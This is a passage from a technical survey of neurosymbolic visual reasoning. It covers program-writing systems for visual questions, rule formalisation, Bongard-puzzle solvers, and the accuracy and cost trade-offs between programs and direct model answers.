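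ViperGPT and VisProg also keep their vision models frozen, so they don't learn from wrong answers. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) describes a method for training the vision models that VisProg's programs use. DeepSeek-V3 writes the programs for the training questions, and training progresses from programs with one vision model call to programs with four. This resembles NS-CL's curriculum, except that the programs are written before training starts.

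### Questions about sets of objects

By 2026, researchers were also testing programs on questions that do need exact operations. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Set Program Synthesizer*, went back to a small DSL and trained a model to write programs in it. One of their questions asks which noodles on a shop shelf have the most calories:

`SELECT(MAX(calories), FILTER(objects, class='noodles'))`

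An object detector finds five packets. Text-recognition software looks for a calorie figure on each one, and a lookup table supplies any figure it can't find. The values are 210, 220, 190, 240 and 200, so the program returns the packet with 240.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small multimodal model, writes the programs. It first learned by imitating correct programs and then from rewards. A reward for the final answer gives no credit to a program that is nearly right, so Cheng and colleagues also ran every step of the written program and compared the results with those of the correct program. If the correct filter returns objects 1, 2 and 4 and the written one returns 1, 2 and 3, the two sets share two of four distinct objects, so the step scores 0.5. The reward is the sum of these scores over the best pairing of steps between the two programs.

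The Set-VQA benchmark has 60,000 synthetic images and 50,000 real ones of shelves, desks and streets. The evaluation also included 5,000 questions about sets of objects in GQA's photographs, and five program structures left out of training.

| System | Set-VQA | GQA photographs | New program structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, answering directly | 38.6% | 35.1% | 21.3% |
| ViperGPT | 34.5% | 29.8% | 24.1% |
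| Trained writer, imitation only | 73.5% | 67.2% | 58.2% |
| Trained writer, reward for answers | 86.1% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Trained writer, reward for steps | 93.8% | 89.9% | 88.9% |

The comparison with direct answering is unfair to the direct models, which weren't trained on the 80,000 Set-VQA questions used to train the program writer. The 55-point gap therefore combines the effects of the program and the training. Missing information explains little of the gap, since the larger Qwen model's score rose only to 42.1% when Cheng and colleagues put the lookup table's facts into the prompt.

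When the trained writer was rewarded for answers, 86.1% of its answers were right but only 79.5% of its programs matched the reference programs, so some right answers came from different programs. Some of those programs may be harmless rewordings. However, the model did much worse on new program structures than the one rewarded for steps, which suggests that others were spurious.

In Cheng and colleagues' results, wrong programs reduced accuracy more than perception errors did, although they conclude that perception is now the bottleneck. Replacing the detector's output with the correct objects raised accuracy by only 1.3 points, while wrong programs lowered it by 4.9 points. For the most deeply nested programs, the gain was 1.5 points and the loss was 13.4.

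### The same rule with more objects

In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) fine-tuned vision-language models to answer directly, using images with few objects, and tested them on images with more objects but the same rule. One task was to check whether an image of handwritten 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. The others were to add two handwritten numbers and to check whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour.

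The fine-tuned models were accurate on images like those in training but failed on images with more objects. ViperGPT and Prism, two systems that separate perception from reasoning, did well on some tasks and badly on others. In Prism, a vision model describes the picture and a language model reasons about the description.

Chen and colleagues got the most consistent results from a simpler design, in which a vision-language model only reads the objects and software compiles the rule into a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates. For example, if the model reads two numbers as 640 and 280, the circuit receives them in binary as 1010000000 and 0100011000 and returns their sum, 1110011000, which is 920. Larger vision-language models read the objects better but didn't necessarily reason better.

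Reading errors still add up, as they do in digit sums, because a single misread digit flips the answer to the odd-or-even question. The test also uses synthetic images, and people supplied every rule in logical form.

### Turning a written rule into a formula

Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, tested whether a language model can translate a rule from ordinary language into a logical formula. The model receives a description of the rule and a list of yes-or-no variables with their meanings. An automatic check sends syntax errors back to the model for correction.

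Two formulas can look different but mean the same thing, so Bortolotti and colleagues compare which combinations of values each one allows. For example, the rule that the car moves forward if the light is green and the road is clear allows seven of the eight combinations of the three variables. A model might instead write that the car moves forward if and only if the light is green and the road is clear, which allows only four combinations, all among those seven. This formula's precision is 4/4 = 1, its recall is 4/7 ≈ 0.57, and its F1 is 0.73.

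Low recall matters most when the formula is used as a network's final layer, which gives zero probability to any combination the formula forbids. With the wrong formula above, the system could never predict a car driving through a red light, even if the picture showed one.

The team tested eleven open-weight models on 18 tasks, including digit sums, Sudoku and driving rules.

| Model | F1 | Formulas with syntax errors |
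|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.79 | 8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.71 | 4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.66 | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.37 | 31% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.04 | 56% |

These scores are averages over five output formats and two prompt styles. Models did better when they wrote Python that builds the formula (0.45 to 0.58, depending on the library) than when they wrote the formula directly (0.33 and 0.36). More detailed descriptions raised the average F1 from 0.33 to 0.46, so the person still has to state the rule carefully. On a separate set of harder scheduling and puzzle-like problems, gpt-oss-120b scored only 0.32.

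Bortolotti and colleagues then trained networks with the formulas from the best prompt and format. All 18 of gpt-oss-120b's formulas were usable, and 16 allowed exactly the right combinations. On average, the networks did about as well as those trained with the experts' formulas. Smaller models produced no usable formula for six or seven of the 18 tasks. The clearest harm came from a Qwen3-8B formula that allowed only 2% of the valid combinations and lowered the network's F1 by 0.11. A formula that allowed 1.75 times as many combinations as it should have did little damage, because the network can still learn from its training data to avoid the extra ones.

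The models received the list of variables, so the experiment doesn't show whether they can choose good symbols. A correct formula also doesn't prevent reasoning shortcuts, which depend on what the network has learned to represent with each variable.

### Programs with numbers left open

Some rules contain numbers that nobody would state in words. Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, using the Bongard problems, a set of visual puzzles from 1970. Each puzzle has six drawings that follow a rule and six that don't, and the solver must state the rule. In one puzzle, the rule separates elongated shapes from compact ones.

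A program can measure how compact a shape is, for instance with 4π × area / perimeter², which is 1 for a circle, 0.79 for a square and 0.50 for a rectangle four times as long as it is wide. But a language model can't easily predict the right threshold between "compact" and "elongated". Langenfeld and colleagues therefore let the model leave the threshold open and specify only a plausible range for it.

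Their system works in these steps:

1. A vision-language model proposes twelve rules in English. For half of them, its prompt contains the solutions to the three preceding puzzles, and for the other half, the solutions to three random ones.
2. For each rule, the model writes ten Python programs that classify a drawing.
3. Bayesian optimisation fits the open numbers in each program. It tries a value, estimates from the scores so far which other values look promising, and tries one of those, for 15 rounds.
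4. If a program still misclassifies some drawings, the model revises it once and the fitting runs again.
5. The best programs vote on new drawings, provided that they classify at least 90% of the example drawings correctly. If no program is that good, the vision-language model judges the drawings directly.

Fitting the numbers this way doesn't need a gradient, which a hard threshold can't usefully provide.

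Given the correct rule, Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified held-out drawings with 83.5% accuracy when it judged them directly, 82.1% when it used only programs and 86.5% when it used both. GPT-4o did worse with programs alone (72.7%) than by direct judgement (77.5%), and best with both (79.0%).

| Method | Concepts | Numbers | Sameness | Size | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judgement | 90.4% | 87.8% | 84.5% | 97.2% | 74.4% |
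| Programs | 85.8% | 75.6% | 89.3% | 93.1% | 79.2% |
| Both | 91.9% | 83.3% | 89.3% | 95.8% | 81.5% |

Programs did better at comparing shapes and judging positions but worse on number puzzles. Programs are usually good at counting, but they probably did worse here because they first have to identify which parts of a drawing to count.

When the system had to find the rules itself, it solved 51 of 99 puzzles with Claude and 31 with GPT-4o, up from 44 and 24 without the programs. People solve about 47 on average. These puzzles are famous, so the models' training data may have included the solutions. Langenfeld and colleagues tested this by swapping the two groups of drawings, which barely changed the accuracy. But they ran that test on the task in which the model already has the rule, so it is weak evidence of whether the model remembers the published rules. Both models are also old by late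 2026 standards.

### A model proposes, a checker tests

The Bongard system tests each candidate rule but doesn't use failed rules to find better ones. *Think-Verify-Revise* (Afshari, Basci and colleagues, 2026) puts each rule's score into the prompt for the next rule. The paper applies this loop to 4 × 4 Sudoku boards made of small images, half of which are valid boards and half of which contain an error.

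Llama 4 Maverick, a vision-language model, takes three boards labelled "valid" or "invalid" and writes one logical rule. It may use five predicates, which test whether two cells share a row, a column, a block, a position or a value. The correct rule requires that if two different cells share a row, column or block, then their values differ. Software turns the rule into a soft calculation, using 1 − a + ab for "if A then B", where a and b are the truth values of A and B. If the vision network gives a probability of 0.9 that two cells in the same row have the same value, then a = 1 and b = 0.1, so the rule holds to degree 0.1. If the cells share no row, column or block, then a = 0 and the rule holds fully. The calculation is differentiable, so the vision network can train on the board labels through the rule.

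If the trained system doesn't separate valid boards from invalid ones well enough, the model receives its earlier rules with their scores and tries again, up to 20 times. AUC, the score in the next table, is the chance that the system rates a random valid board above a random invalid one.

| Images in the cells | Attempts needed | AUC in the rule search | AUC on ten other sets of boards | Best earlier system on those sets |
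|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 19 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Letters | 13 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Japanese characters | 9 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Clothing | none found | – | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The three successful searches produced different formulas, all equivalent to the correct rule. But the experiment is weaker evidence than this suggests. The five predicates nearly state the rules of Sudoku. The loop was meant to stop when AUC on the test boards reached 0.95, so the test data helped choose the rule, yet the reported score for letters is below that threshold. Afshari and colleagues also used a hand-written version of the rule to choose the vision network's design.

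Afshari and colleagues attribute the improvement over earlier systems mainly to the vision network, which compares images by distance in a large vector space and doesn't have to name each symbol. The gains don't come from finding a rule, because the earlier systems already had an equivalent one written by people. They also used the rule from the digit search for all four kinds of image, including clothing images, for which the language model found no rule.

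In *Cross-Domain Demo-to-Code via Neurosymbolic Counterfactual Reasoning*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) use a similar loop to adapt a video demonstration for a robot. A vision-language model proposes changes to the steps, and a symbolic simulator checks that each step is possible after the previous one. For instance, if the demonstrator's screws were in a box but the robot's are loose on a table, the robot has to fetch a magnet first.

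Zhu (2026), in *Think Through a Bottleneck*, found that performance also depends on what information passes between the stages. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro first stated a rule in words, then wrote code in a separate call that received the rule and the examples but none of the earlier reasoning. When the code failed, the model revised the rule and rewrote the code from scratch. This raised scores on ARC-AGI-2 by up to 14 points over a loop that edits the code directly. Writing out the same rule without separating the stages did much worse, probably because the model can then patch the code to fit the examples and ignore the rule.

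### Moving the program into the network

The opposite approach uses programs only for training. Mo and Liu's model for finding objects in 3D rooms learned from English versions of program runs and answers without an executor. Their ablations show where the programs helped. Multi3DRefer and ScanRefer both use people's descriptions of objects.

| Version | ScanRefer | Multi3DRefer |
|---|---|---|
| Full training, with written steps | 58.4 | 59.2 |
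| Full training, answering without written steps | 56.8 | 58.2 |
| Final stage trained on answers only, without rewards | 51.5 | 55.3 |
| No training on program runs | 48.2 | 36.7 |

Leaving the program runs out of training lowered scores by 10 points on one test and 22 on the other, but skipping the written steps when answering lowered them by less than 2. So most of what the model gained from programs was in its weights by the end of training. The model can therefore skip the steps to answer faster, but the steps are a weak guide to how it reaches an answer, since it can usually reach one without them.

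The programs also transferred to new wording better than the concept networks of the older system, NS3D. After training only on synthetic descriptions, Mo and Liu's model found 36.5% of the objects that people described in Nr3D, while NS3D found 7.3% under the same conditions. Even after training on Nr3D itself, NS3D found fewer than their model did. During the reward stage, the model began to write steps that combine two sets of objects, such as "intersection" and "union", which its program examples didn't contain. Compared with imitation alone, the reward stage raised accuracy by 2.7 points on descriptions that needed six or more steps and lowered it by 1.8 points on those that needed four or fewer.

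Since OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, some frontier multimodal models have combined written reasoning with running code. They can crop, enlarge or rotate a picture, or run Python on it, while they reason. In ViperGPT, Codex writes the whole program without seeing the picture, whereas a model that calls tools sees each result before it chooses the next step. If a search for children in the picture finds nobody, the model can notice and try again. It still writes the final answer itself, as it does when it only reasons in writing, so the answer may not follow from the tool results.

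Cheng and colleagues tested a weaker version of this by giving a multimodal model the same detector, text reader and lookup table that their program's executor uses. The model called these tools through ordinary language. It scored 51.2% on Set-VQA, better than any model without tools but 42 points below the trained program writer. Their baselines are much weaker than the frontier models of late 2026, which may have closed much of this gap.

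### What a program costs, and when it is worth it

Answering a question with a program can take many more neural network calls than answering it directly. To find a drink without alcohol among ten on a table, ViperGPT makes one call to write the program, one to find the drinks, up to ten to name them and up to ten to check whether they contain alcohol. A multimodal model can answer in one call. Surís and colleagues reduce the delay by running many programs at once and grouping their calls, but the amount of computation stays the same.

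Searching for a program takes more computation when a large language model writes the candidates. For each rule it checks, the Bongard system writes ten programs and tries 15 settings of each. *Think-Verify-Revise* trains a vision network for each valid rule the language model proposes. The version of Zhu's method that scored 88% on ARC-AGI-2 cost about $4 per puzzle.

Generated code can also fail to run. Khandelwal and colleagues found that 1% to 2% of ViperGPT's programs crashed on the datasets it was designed for, 3% on free-text A-OKVQA questions, and 12% to 18% on multiple-choice tests. Another 1% to 3% of the multiple-choice programs weren't valid Python. A system can catch a crash and fall back on a direct answer. Programs that run normally but rely on wrong facts, like the one that overlooks the truck, are harder to handle.

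The extra work of writing a program is most worthwhile for questions that combine exact operations over several objects, such as finding the largest value, excluding some objects or applying one rule to a growing number of them. On Set-VQA, even with the lookup facts in its prompt, the larger Qwen model answered 51% of single-step questions correctly but only 29% of questions that exclude some objects. The trained program writer scored 98% and 90%. Programs also helped with positions and shape comparisons in the Bongard puzzles. For everyday questions about a single photograph, and for judgements about what a drawing represents, the evidence favours asking the vision model directly.
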